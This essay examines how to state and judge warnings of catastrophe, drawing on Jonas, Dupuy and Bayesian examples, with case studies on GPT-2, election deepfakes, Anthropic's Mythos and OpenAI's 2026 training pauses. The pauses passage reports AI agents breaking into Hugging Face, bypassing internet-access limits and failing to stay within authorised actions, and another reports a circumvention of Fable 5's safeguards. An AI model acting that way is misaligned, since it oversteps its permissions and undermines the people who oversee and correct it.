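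Conditional statements protect a speaker from this charge only if her audience remembers the condition, and then they may protect her too well. If an emissions scenario is a projection and never a prediction, as RealClimate insists, nothing that happens to emissions can show that it was mistaken. Likewise, a warning of "24% if nobody regulates AI" can't be shown to be mistaken once any regulation passes, however weak. Zhang and colleagues accept that direct evidence will never fully settle some claims about counterfactual states, and propose scoring them provisionally, partly by comparison with other forecasters. That can identify a forecaster whose estimates are far from everyone else's, but not an error that all the forecasters share.

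A more useful safeguard is to state assumptions that people can check. A scenario may assume a price for solar panels or a growth rate for coal use, and these can prove wrong even if the scenario's main condition never holds. A forecaster who expects disaster from unregulated AI could likewise say how fast she expects its abilities to grow, or how often she expects current systems to evade their developers' controls.

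### One AI estimate, three ways

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher believes AI has a 24% chance of killing everyone within ten years if companies and governments add nothing to today's safeguards, and a 4% chance if governments require outside inspections and can halt a dangerous project. She thinks these rules are 70% likely. If the adoption of the rules is no evidence of how severe the danger is, her overall estimate is 0.04 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.30, or 10%.

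She could write, "There is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years." An insurer or a planner comparing dangers could use this estimate. But it leaves out her confidence in the new rules and how much she thinks they would help, so it wouldn't help a legislator decide how to vote on them. He might even conclude that the risk is 10% whether or not the rules pass, when it would be more than twice that without them.

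Or she could write, "If companies and governments add nothing to the safeguards in force in October 2026, there is a 24% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years." Including the date fixes what "nothing changes" means, even if new laws pass later. But the sentence leaves out her expectation that governments will act, and it doesn't show how much she thinks new rules would help. She could believe it and still think they would reduce the risk only to 23%. A newspaper that dropped the condition would report a figure nearly two and a half times her unconditional estimate.

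The longest version is: "The chance that AI kills everyone within ten years is 24% if companies and governments add nothing to the safeguards in force in October 2026, and 4% if governments require outside inspections and can halt a dangerous project. I think governments are 70% likely to adopt these rules." A reader can work out the overall risk of 10% from this, or replace the 70% with their own estimate. The legislator can see that making the rules ten percentage points more likely would cut the risk by two percentage points.

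As Yudkowsky would point out, it still leaves out her reasons. It also leaves out the chance of disaster if governments pass the rules but hardly enforce them. The 70% is also the part her announcement is most likely to change.

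## The case for announcing disaster in order to prevent it

In the Book of Jonah, God sends the prophet to Nineveh, where he announces that the city will be overthrown in forty days. He attaches no condition to the warning, but the people fast and put on sackcloth, and their king hopes that God may relent. God does, and spares the city, which makes Jonah so angry that he asks to die.

Jonah explains that he ran away because he knew God was merciful. Many readers have supposed that he minded looking like a false prophet. He doesn't say so, but the Bible gives him grounds. According to Deuteronomy, a prediction that fails did not come from God, which would make Jonah's prophecy wrong. But according to Jeremiah, God relents when a nation he has threatened mends its ways. Every prophecy of doom then contains an unspoken "unless you change", so Jonah's was a business-as-usual estimate and Nineveh's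 survival doesn't count against it. The people of Nineveh must have suspected an "unless", or they would have had no reason to fast.

At the end of the Book of Jonah, Jonah is sulking over a dead plant that had given him shade, and God asks whether He shouldn't care about Nineveh, a city of more than 120,000 people. On this view, a prophet of doom should hope to be wrong. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas based part of his ethics on that hope. Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher who draws on Jonas, went further and argued that people don't really believe in a disaster if they are told it will happen unless they act.

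### Jonas and the priority of the bad prognosis

Jonas published *The Imperative of Responsibility* in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. He thought that modern technology could now destroy the conditions for human life, a danger no earlier ethics had needed to consider, and that nobody could reliably predict its distant effects. He wrote that this uncertainty itself calls for a new rule, which is to listen more to the prophecy of doom than to the prophecy of salvation (passage reproduced in Gabriel 2018, *Hans Jonas Textblatt 1*). People usually treat such uncertainty as a reason to carry on, reasoning that the benefit is real and the harm is doubtful.

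He based this on a distinction between avoiding the worst and pursuing the best. Jonas allowed that someone may, in some circumstances, stake everything other people have to ward off the greatest evil, but never to bring about the greatest good. He thought the great ventures of technology could not justify such a stake, because people undertake them to improve on what they already have, not to rescue it.

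Suppose a new technology has a 99% chance of doubling everyone's income and a 1% chance of ending humanity. An economist might multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add the results. Jonas would refuse the bet however large the promised income. According to *Living with Uncertainty* (Dupuy and Grinbaum, 2005), he thought it had become morally irresponsible even to handle such choices by assigning probabilities to the outcomes.

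Jonas also valued fear as a way of finding things out, which he called the "heuristics of fear". People discover what they care about by imagining its loss, as a family may learn what their house means to them when someone proposes to sell it.

Jonas's rule is for listeners, such as a government deciding which of two forecasts to act on. It doesn't require forecasters to make their forecasts gloomier. A researcher could publish honest estimates of a 24% chance of catastrophe without new regulations and a 4% chance with them, and a legislator who followed Jonas would vote for the regulations.

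Jonas also defended forecasters whose predicted disasters do not happen. He wrote that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", and that it would be deeply unjust to mock the alarmists later because things had not turned out so badly. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, a review in the Claremont Review of Books, takes him to mean that such a prediction has a practical purpose, not a theoretical one. Jonas added that "to have been wrong may have been their merit". The "may" is necessary because a prophet who was simply mistaken can offer the same defence.

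### Why people don't believe what they know

Dupuy set out his theory, which he calls enlightened doomsaying, in a 2002 French book. It was published in English in 2023 as *How to Think About Catastrophe*. In a review titled *Making Catastrophe 'Possible'*, Childs describes the book as an attempt to make doomsaying possible again. In his Stanford profile, *Jean-Pierre Dupuy*, Dupuy calls his view a third position beyond fatalism and complacency.

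The case starts from an argument Dupuy made in a paper given at Stanford in 2005, that disbelief, rather than ignorance, stops people from acting against a catastrophe. They often know that it is coming and still don't believe it. He quotes the philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that before August 1914 a war with Germany had seemed to him both probable and impossible. When it came, Bergson was struck by how easily it had become real. Dupuy and Grinbaum add a principle from the English researcher David Fleming, that a community tends to admit a danger only as far as it thinks a solution exists.

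Dupuy gives climate change as another example in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*. Forecasts of warming by 2100 ranged from two to six degrees, and he attributes half of that range to uncertainty about what people would do to cut emissions. He finds it absurd to suppose that people were failing to act because they couldn't predict their own reaction. They are like the driver who puts a probability on running the next red light.

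Dupuy traces both the prevention paradox and the failure to heed warnings to the ordinary picture of time, which he calls "occurring time". In this picture the future branches at each decision, and disaster lies along some of the branches. A warning describes the future on one of those branches, or "what it would have been had preventive measures not been taken". Dupuy accepts the logic of this business-as-usual estimate, but objects that a disaster on one branch among many doesn't seem real enough to fear. If people prevent it anyway, it stays unreal, and their efforts look useless afterwards.

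A memory of 1914 and a general principle are weak evidence for a claim about how people react to danger. Schubert also offered no data for the similar suspicion that unconditional predictions move people more than warnings do. People do sometimes act on a conditional warning, as Dupuy and Grinbaum concede in saying that the barrier to belief is not absolute.

### Noah in mourning

Dupuy illustrates what a prophet should do instead with a parable by Günther Anders, a German philosopher who wrote about the catastrophes of the twentieth century. Noah is tired of predicting a flood that never comes and that nobody takes seriously. One day he puts on sackcloth and ashes, which only someone mourning a child or a wife may wear. A crowd gathers and asks who has died. He tells them that many people have, and that they themselves are the dead. When they ask when it happened, he says "Tomorrow".

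Noah then tells them, "The day after tomorrow, the flood will be something that has been." Nobody will be left to mourn them by then, so he has come to mourn them in advance. He goes home, washes off the ashes and returns to his workshop. That evening a carpenter knocks and offers to help build an ark, so that the prophecy "may become false". A roofer follows with the same offer, because it is raining over the mountains.

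Noah speaks of the coming flood in the past tense, so his listeners look back on it as something that has already happened to them, and this makes them believe in it. But the carpenter can't think his own death is settled, since he offers to help prevent it. The rain over the mountains may also have persuaded the roofer as much as Noah's ashes did. The builders can't stop the flood with an ark, but they can make the claim that everyone will drown false.

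### Projected time

Dupuy tries to supply the logic for Anders's story. He proposes replacing the tree with a loop, which he calls "projected time". In projected time, the future is as fixed as the past. People's expectations of the future affect their actions, and those actions produce that future. A forecast that still holds after people react to it is the fixed point that Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon looked for in 1954. Dupuy uses "prophet" in a secular sense to mean anyone who searches for this fixed point.

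His best example is French economic planning as the official Pierre Massé conceived it. The planners wanted to present a future attractive and credible enough that people would act to bring it about. If every firm expects the economy to grow and invests accordingly, it may well grow. Dupuy and Grinbaum apply the same reasoning to nanotechnology. Public expectations influence bans and research, which in turn influence what the technology becomes. Forecasters who only extend a trend, or who draw up scenarios as if from outside, leave out their own influence.

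A prophet of doom must describe a future so repellent that people will prevent it, but this breaks the loop of projected time, in which an event that belongs to neither the present nor the future is impossible. If people prevent the disaster, it was never possible, so there was nothing to prevent. Dupuy compares the prophet to a judge, found in Voltaire's *Zadig* and Philip K. Dick's "The Minority Report", who kills people destined to commit crimes. Because they die before committing any crimes, the judge loses his reason for killing them. Dupuy accepts that the catastrophe can't be the fixed point.

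He proposes that people fix their minds on a disaster repellent and credible enough to make them prevent it, "barring an accident". The accident has a very small probability, ε, so prevention works with probability 1 − ε. Because the disaster remains in the future as an accident, it can still frighten people into preventing it. If ε were zero, the disaster would no longer be in the future and could not frighten anyone.

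Ordinary probability can reproduce part of this. Suppose disaster is 40% likely without a response, and people respond fully to any announced chance above zero but do nothing if told it is zero. If a full response leaves a 1% risk, a forecaster can announce 1% and be right. If a full response removes the risk entirely, no announcement can be right, because announcing any positive chance would reduce the risk to zero and announcing zero would leave it at 40%. So the situation does change abruptly at ε = 0, as he claims.

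Dupuy would not accept this translation. He says the accident is an actual part of a partly indeterminate future, not a branch that might or might not happen. He compares the two outcomes to superposed states in quantum mechanics and refers readers to his book for the full argument. But the translation shows a difficulty that the quantum comparison doesn't obviously remove. The prophet can truthfully announce only a 1% probability, whereas Noah told his listeners that they were already dead. People prudent enough to respond fully to 1% don't need a prophet. To move anyone less prudent, the prophet has to make them believe something stronger than the truth.

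A disaster can also be fated in a more modest sense and still be worth preventing. A danger with a constant yearly chance of striking, however small, will strike eventually. At 1% a year, the chance that it strikes within a century is 63%, and at 0.1% a year it is under 10%. A prophet could honestly say that such a disaster is certain in the end, and people could still put it off for a very long time by lowering the yearly chance. This might apply to nuclear war for as long as countries keep the weapons, but it doesn't apply to a one-off danger or one that people could remove for good.

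### Whether the prophet deceives the public

A forecaster who thinks disaster is 30% likely and announces that it is certain is lying, even if she does it to save her listeners. Jonas came close to accepting such lies. He wondered whether an ecological crisis might require a benign tyranny, and whether its rulers might have to use what Plato called a noble lie, though he described this as a "dangerous game of mass deception". He also wrote that political science might need a new Machiavelli, who would have to teach in secret. Marianna Gensabella Furnari criticized the noble lie as a self-contradictory solution, because it forces on people a responsibility that ought to come from their freedom.

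Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, replies that Jonas meant these remarks to frighten, so that readers who dread tyranny and deception would change their habits willingly before force became the only option. On this reading, the lie is part of the disaster Jonas warns of, not a means of preventing it. This fits his method well, but if he raised the possibility of tyranny mainly for its effect, readers may reasonably wonder which of his other predictions he raised for the same reason.

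Dupuy has a better answer to the charge, since he publishes his reasoning, including the role of the accident. A reader who knowingly adopts projected time isn't deceived. But most of a prophet's audience will still think of time as branching and will hear "this disaster is fated" as a plain prediction. Dupuy recommends projected time because it is coherent and suited to overcoming disbelief, and he offers no evidence that the future really is fixed. Passing on a useful fiction to people who will take it for fact is harder to defend than adopting it oneself.

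A prophet can avoid the problem by making the fiction obvious. Nobody in Noah's crowd thinks they are actually dead, and the audience of a novel or film about the aftermath of a nuclear war can look back on the disaster without being told anything false. This approach gives up the claim that the disaster is fated but keeps the change of viewpoint, which may be what makes the warning effective.

### Whether the rule forbids opposite courses

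As Dinneen notes, scholars generally credit Jonas with laying the foundations of the precautionary principle, although Jonas never used the term. Official versions of the principle hold that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against grave harm. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) quotes one of the stronger versions, which holds that people should phase out or significantly restrict any activity that could lead to catastrophe by a scientifically plausible mechanism.

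A leak from a laboratory studying dangerous viruses could start a pandemic, so the rule requires governments to restrict the research. But restricting it could leave the world without a vaccine when a natural pandemic arrives. If the rule applies to restrictions as well as to research, it forbids both, even though governments have to choose one.

The philosopher Peterson raised a more formal objection by showing that certain precise versions of the principle conflict with other standards of rational choice. Defenders answered that the principle was meant for situations where nobody can assign probabilities or compare the values at stake. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends Peterson's results to those situations.

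Defenders can retreat to a weaker claim. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* points out that some people treat the principle as a condition on how to make decisions, not as a rule that picks the decision. A requirement to investigate the worst outcomes before starting anything forbids neither course, but it also doesn't settle what a government should do about the laboratory.

Jonas's distinction works better when only one course risks a catastrophe. A laboratory that risked a pandemic to make a better face cream would fail his test. When both courses risk a catastrophe, he gives no way to choose except to ask which catastrophe is more likely or worse, which is the kind of calculation he hoped to avoid. If the research has a 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic and a 1% chance of preventing an equally bad one, it should go on.

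Dupuy rejects the precautionary principle too, partly because it treats scientific uncertainty as the cause of inaction, while he thinks the real obstacle is disbelief. But his own method, like the principle, doesn't show which danger is greater. Projected time would equally support a Noah who mourned the victims of the laboratory leak and one who mourned the victims of the natural pandemic. Someone has to make ordinary estimates of the two risks and decide which is greater before anyone treats either danger as fated.

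### The prophet's next prophecy

Dupuy admits that prophets of doom get no credit whether or not the disaster comes. If it comes, nobody is grateful for the warning, and some people may accuse the prophet of causing it. If it doesn't, people mock the prophet as a Cassandra. Dupuy points out that this is a poor comparison, because nobody heeded Cassandra, whereas the disaster may have been averted because people heeded the warning.

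Jonas called the mockery unjust, and his defence depends on judging a warning by what the warner knew. Dupuy illustrates this way of judging with an urn in which two-thirds of the balls are black. Betting on black is right, even if the ball drawn turns out to be white. But he thinks some moral choices have to be judged partly by their outcomes. People judge a drunk driver who skids over a crossing more harshly if a child was on it, and he believes that only the outcome can show whether humanity was right to develop its technology as it has. By that standard, people who ignored a warning and escaped disaster would seem to have chosen well, so Jonas's defence of the alarmist works better if warnings are judged like bets on the urn.

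Losing people's trust has consequences even when the loss is unjust. In the earlier example, where the probability of a response equals the figure the forecaster announces, the honest, self-consistent figure was about 29.6%. If she announces certain doom and everyone believes her, the chance of disaster falls to 5%, a reduction of nearly 25 percentage points. Suppose that people then take her only half as seriously. When she next announces 29.6% for a similar danger, the chance of disaster will be 34.8%, about five points higher than if they still trusted her. After five such dangers, these increases add up to more than the original reduction.

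The "half" is invented, and experiments would have to measure how much belief people really lose. Anders seems to have expected a large loss, since his Noah resorts to sackcloth only after years of announcing a flood that didn't come. A prophet who is sure that the present danger threatens everyone's survival may accept the loss, because if the disaster isn't prevented there will be no later dangers to warn about. But if she is wrong about the threat, people may also be less likely to believe others who warn of floods and epidemics.

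## The charge that past warnings were overblown

Jonas defends the prophet by arguing that the warning may have prevented the disaster, but anyone whose predicted disaster fails to arrive can say the same. A man who burns incense every night to keep comets away can credit the incense each time no comet comes. The claim "it did not happen because we acted" is therefore not evidence that the danger was real.

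### What a quiet outcome is worth

If no disaster follows a warning, that counts slightly against the person who gave it, even when people responded. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of disaster at 40% without a response and 5% with one, while a sceptic thinks the danger is imaginary. A listener initially thinks each is equally likely to be right.

If nobody responds to the warning, the chance that nothing happens is 60% if the forecaster is right and 100% if the sceptic is. When nothing happens, the listener's confidence in the forecaster should therefore fall from 50% to 0.6/(0.6 + 1), or 37.5%. If people do respond, the chance that nothing happens is 95% if the forecaster is right and still 100% if the sceptic is, so the listener's confidence should fall only to 48.7%.

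So if people respond to her warning and nothing happens, the response explains why the listener should lose only a little trust in her, but it doesn't give the listener a reason to trust her more. These small losses add up. If this happens ten times, the listener should trust her about as much as if people had ignored one warning and nothing had happened.

In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. His examples include the *New Republic*'s 1964 claim that the world had entered an age of famine, the belief in the early 1970s that the planet couldn't sustain four billion people (half the present number), peak oil, and the zombie apocalypse.

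People hearing a new prediction of catastrophe have good reason to remember this record. But Lewis doesn't separate the predictions that were wrong from those that people acted on, such as earlier warnings of famine. He makes an exception for nuclear war, which he considers a real threat to humanity's existence, and says that dismantling weapons has reduced the risk. He can accept this "we acted" defence for nuclear war because the effects of a hydrogen bomb are known without a war.

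### Who gains from alarm

Many sceptics also think that AI companies warn about their products to sell them. Naureckas (2026), of the media watchdog FAIR, quotes Brian Phillips of The Ringer, who wrote that "wildly overwrought claims" had driven the industry from the beginning, many of them about how destructive its products could be.

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) gives the most developed version of the argument. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence against smoking, and decided to respond by calling for more research. Other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives are doing something new by exaggerating a distant danger, which makes present harms look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built.

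Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023 several executives, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models, and none of them observed it. European politicians were then negotiating the AI Act and worrying about discrimination and deepfakes. By September the president of the European Commission was repeating the industry's language about existential risk and praising voluntary American rules, and some months later she pushed to weaken the Act. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story about existential risk worked than that they secretly agreed on it.

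This may well explain why politicians listened, but a company can also profit from saying something true. The accusation matters more for how much evidence its warnings provide. Suppose a company has a 90% chance of announcing that its new model is dangerous if it is, and an 80% chance if it isn't, because the announcement pays either way. A listener who hears it, and who thought danger and safety equally likely, should raise their estimate of the chance of danger only to 53%. Now suppose a researcher with nothing to gain has a 60% chance of raising the alarm if the model is dangerous and a 10% chance if it isn't. Her warning should raise the same listener's estimate from 50% to 86%.

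If the critics are right about the motive, people should disregard the company's announcement and have somebody else examine the model, rather than conclude that it is safe. The accusation also fits some warners badly, such as Jacob Coxon, who gave up his job at Anthropic.

Rival companies also make this accusation. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then offers to sell people a shelter for $100 million. OpenAI had faced a similar charge seven years earlier.

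### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of writing in convincing English, and withheld the full version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misuses that OpenAI feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam, but gave no probability for any of them. The company called its decision an experiment and said it was "not sure" it was right.

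The warning was about what people might do on a large scale with the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. As a precaution, OpenAI first published a version with 117 million parameters, then released larger ones in stages to give people time to study them and prepare. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model themselves, and it released the full version in November.

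Headlines described OpenAI's GPT-2 as "too dangerous to release", a phrase that doesn't appear in the company's announcement. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called one such headline "overwrought", though GPT-2 impressed her. Another critic, in a post that Zeus News reproduced, mocked OpenAI's "puffy press release" and wrote that the world had "promptly lost its mind". EFF, a digital-rights group, objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up.

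Jeremy Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that most academic specialists thought GPT-2 was nothing special and suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity. Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind it, thought it was important because every layperson he had spoken to was amazed. But he estimated that anybody could build a copy for about $100,000, so withholding the model would allow a couple of months for discussion and keep it from small organisations, but a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily afford its own. He didn't know whether OpenAI should release it.

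When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers working with the company had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, and OpenAI conceded that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

The defence that precautions prevented the harm is weak in the case of GPT-2, because the precaution was slight and didn't last. *How to Share Dangerous AI* notes that five other groups had replicated the full model by the time of OpenAI's six-month report. From November 2019 anyone could download the original. If the full model had been a serious danger in 2019, the harm should have shown up after that, but The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports, seven years later, that the feared harms never occurred.

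Someone defending OpenAI could say that it was thinking about later and better models, and the company did write that it expected its concerns to grow. But in that case GPT-2 was practice for those models, so nobody can count it as a disaster averted.

### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

Before the 2024 elections, many people warned that deepfakes, realistic fake recordings and images made with AI, could mislead voters on a large scale. In January 2024, some New Hampshire voters received phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the state's primary. In February, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that automated calls using AI voices were illegal without the recipient's consent, and twenty technology companies promised to work together against deceptive AI election content.

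The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan were among those who later called the fear exaggerated. They examined 78 election deepfakes and found that half weren't meant to deceive anyone, and that people could have made much the same deceptive content cheaply without AI. They concluded that political misinformation isn't mainly an AI problem.

They argue that the fakes people did make added little to what was already possible. This argument is stronger than pointing to elections that passed without disaster, because it would hold even if the companies' precautions had worked perfectly. It doesn't show that better fakes will add little in future elections. The warning is hard to score because the many people who gave it agreed on no figure and often stated no assumption about what platforms and regulators would do.

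### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's warning of April 2026 was more specific. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and could work out ways to exploit them. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread before long, perhaps to people who weren't committed to using them safely, and said that the consequences "could be severe" if this happened without the necessary safeguards.

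Anthropic therefore did not release the model to the public. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than forty other organisations, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a comparable model.

In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus objected that one test was run without sandboxing, a protection that isolates a program from the rest of the computer. He added that freely available models could do a fair amount of what Mythos did, and that it was only incrementally better than its predecessors. Bruce Schneier, in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, called the announcement "very much a PR play" and said it had worked. Specialists consulted for Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*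 agreed that the abilities mattered, but not all accepted the most alarming claims.

Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, argued that little had changed. An earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had already found more than 500 unknown flaws, and Mythos raised the score on a standard security test from 66.6% to 83.1%, which he called solid but incremental. He also cited an experiment in which eight cheap models all found a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that Anthropic had advertised as a discovery. A reader replied that the experimenters had given those models the faulty piece of code, often with hints, whereas Mythos had searched whole programs. The reader is right that these are different tasks, because much of the work of finding a flaw is locating the faulty code.

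Other results suggest a larger jump. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.6 produced working attacks on flaws in the Firefox browser twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos 181 times. These figures are Anthropic's own, but the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. The developer Simon Willison thought that calling a model too dangerous to release was a great way to create buzz, but that the caution was probably warranted.

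In June, Marcus wrote in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that two months had passed, the world had not ended, and Anthropic had released the model after adding some guardrails. He compared this to GPT-2, whose announcement several of Anthropic's founders had helped write, and called the routine "scare, hype, release".

The absence of a catastrophe in those two months is almost no evidence against Anthropic's warning. Anthropic hadn't predicted one by June, and until then only selected organisations could use the model. The public version, Fable 5, also differed from the one the company had withheld. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it used the same underlying model but passed dangerous requests about hacking or biology to a weaker one. Users of the less restricted version, Mythos 5, still needed approval.

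Marcus's complaint about the release is harder to answer. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that general access would need highly robust safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed. Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Anthropic later said that testers had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards in the weeks before launch, so the safeguards must have been well advanced when it said it hadn't yet developed them. They may have passed their last tests that week, but Anthropic had never said in advance how strong safeguards would need to be, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had met its standard or lowered it.

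On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, apparently because someone had found a way round Fable 5's protections, and the company had to disable its Fable and Mythos models for every customer. If Anthropic had been using fear to sell the models, that fear had led to their being taken off the market. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the problem narrow and said that other public models could find the same minor flaws. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* reports that the government lifted the order at the end of the month.

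The precaution's results are also in dispute. In a May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But open-source developers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributed this to overworked volunteers and how recently it had reported the flaws. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found something "fishy" in the data and criticised the company for withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, though a reader pointed out that he couldn't know this without the data he was asking for.

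Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"*, reports that Microsoft fixed 570 flaws in its July update, about 620 in August and about 972 in September, each a record. These counts are evidence that AI had made flaws much easier to find, as Anthropic had said it would, but they don't measure how many attacks the repairs prevented.

On 2 June, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, and that they could release them without safeguards. The forecast was wrong if few companies have such models by June 2027. If many do, and some of the models are freely available, people will be able to see whether attacks become as frequent as Anthropic feared.

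### The pauses of 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks. This was a month after its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face. In September, after an agent in a training run bypassed limits on its internet access, the company paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had more safeguards. At the end of that month the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

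It isn't clear whether anyone has argued that the absence of a catastrophe since these decisions shows the danger wasn't real. Opponents of a slowdown gave other reasons. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, and President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.

The argument would be harder to make here than it was for Mythos, because the pauses followed real break-ins and escapes. A critic couldn't say that nothing had happened, only that nothing worse would have. A few quiet weeks are little evidence of that, and even less while the models are switched off. Critics would have a better chance to make the argument if OpenAI released a repaired GPT-6.1 Astra without incident. They could then say that the company had overreacted, and OpenAI could say that the repairs had worked. To judge between them, outsiders would need to know how often the model overstepped its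 authority before and after the repairs.

### Warnings that come too early

Scott Alexander argues that someone who warns carefully should expect to be wrong several times. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, he imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor says that 100 milligrams may not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 and 500 milligrams. The patient is now sure that the doctor is a fraud, so he takes 1,000 milligrams and dies.

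Alexander thinks critics of AI safety reason like the patient. When California considered a bill that would have required safety testing of the largest models, some objected that its supporters had already worried about models a hundredth and then a tenth of that size, which had turned out to be safe. He answers that AI will become dangerous at some unknown level of ability, and that people should keep checking.

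A patient can have reason to fear the next dose more even as each failed warning lowers his trust in the doctor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the doctor thinks the deadly dose is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 2,000 milligrams. By that estimate, the first 100 milligrams carry a 5% risk. The patient thinks it equally likely that the doctor is wrong and the drug is harmless throughout that range, so he should put the risk at 2.5%. After he survives 500 milligrams, his confidence in the doctor should fall from 50% to 43%. But if the doctor is right, the next step, to 1,000 milligrams, now carries a risk of one in three. The patient should therefore put his own risk at 14%, nearly six times his estimate for the first 100 milligrams.

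The argument works because each dose is larger than the last. Alexander recognizes that it doesn't apply when the danger stays the same from one warning to the next, and gives the example of Penny Panic, who says before every election that the Republicans will make themselves dictators if they win. The more confident she was, the more her failed predictions should count against her. If Penny gives a 90% chance, and a listener thinks she is as likely to be right as someone who thinks the chance is negligible, three Republican terms without a dictatorship should reduce the listener's estimate from 45% to 0.09%. If she gives a 2% chance, the listener should still think her nearly as likely to be right as before.

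Some people who benefit from this argument shouldn't. If someone warned of a 2% chance of catastrophe at every election, it would take 109 uneventful terms, or more than four centuries, for a listener's confidence in her to fall from 50% to 10%. With a 30% warning, it would take seven terms. Low figures can be honest, but a person who wants never to be proved wrong can also choose them, and giving no figure is even safer. OpenAI gave none for GPT-2, and Anthropic gave none when it announced Mythos Preview.

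The drug comparison may also be weaker evidence about AI than it seems. Every drug is toxic at some dose and, to use Alexander's examples, AI will probably be able to hack important systems or help terrorists at some level of ability. That supports checking each new model before release. It doesn't follow that AI will kill everyone at some level of ability, which is the claim sceptics like Lewis dispute.

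### What a warner would have to say in advance

The "we averted it" defence can be tested if the warner makes specific predictions before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose a researcher fears that criminals will use AI to break into hospital computers. She could write: "If a model this capable is freely available before hospitals repair the flaws it can find, there is a 70% chance that attacks will close more than a hundred hospitals in the following year. If hospitals repair nine-tenths of those flaws first, the chance is 10%. I am 90% sure that, before the repairs, testers will be able to break into at least half of the hospitals that let them try."

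The nine-tenths threshold keeps her from claiming credit for a token response. If hospitals repair only a third of the flaws and nothing happens, she can't say the repairs saved them. The test by friendly hackers matters most, because it can count against her even if the response succeeds.

Suppose that a sceptic puts the chance of the closures at 5% whatever hospitals do, and the chance that the testers succeed at 20%. A listener again starts undecided. If the testers get in, and the hospitals then make the repairs and no wave of closures follows, he should be 81% confident in the researcher. If the testers fail, but the hospitals still make the repairs and no wave of closures follows, he should be 11% confident in her. She could say "we averted it" in either case, but he would have reason to believe her only in the first.

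She should also say what would lead her to withdraw the warning or relax the precaution. OpenAI did some of this with GPT-2. In its six-month follow-up, it listed what could change its release plan, including its partners' findings and any misuse of the version it had just published. People could then compare its decision to release the full model with those conditions. Anthropic said in April that releasing a model like Mythos depended on progress with safeguards, but it didn't say how much progress, so Marcus could accuse it of simply changing its mind.

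Somebody other than the warner should judge whether the response was large enough and whether the tests went as she expected, especially if she works for a company that sells the model. For a danger to hospitals, this would settle much of the dispute within a few years. But nobody would be left to report a human extinction, so for that risk nearly all the evidence has to come from tests that the warner names in advance. A warner who names none can point only to the absence of a catastrophe, which is also what we would see if the danger had never existed.

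## Telling an averted disaster from a false alarm

Investigators have three main ways to estimate what would have happened if people had ignored a warning they heeded. They can compare people who prepared with people who didn't, model a world in which nobody acted, or rerun the original projection using what people actually did.

### Comparing people who prepared with people who didn't

Schubert counted Y2K among the disasters that people had worked hard to prevent. Others think there was never much to prevent. Both sides cite the fact that countries and firms prepared very unequally but fared much the same.

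A computer that stored years as two digits might take 2000 to be 1900. Thomas (*What Really Happened in Y2K?*, 2017) recounts a story that in the late 1980s Marks and Spencer rejected a delivery of tinned meat because its stock system took the expiry date, in 2000, to be nearly ninety years in the past. In the 1990s people began to fear that banks, power stations and lifts would all fail at once.

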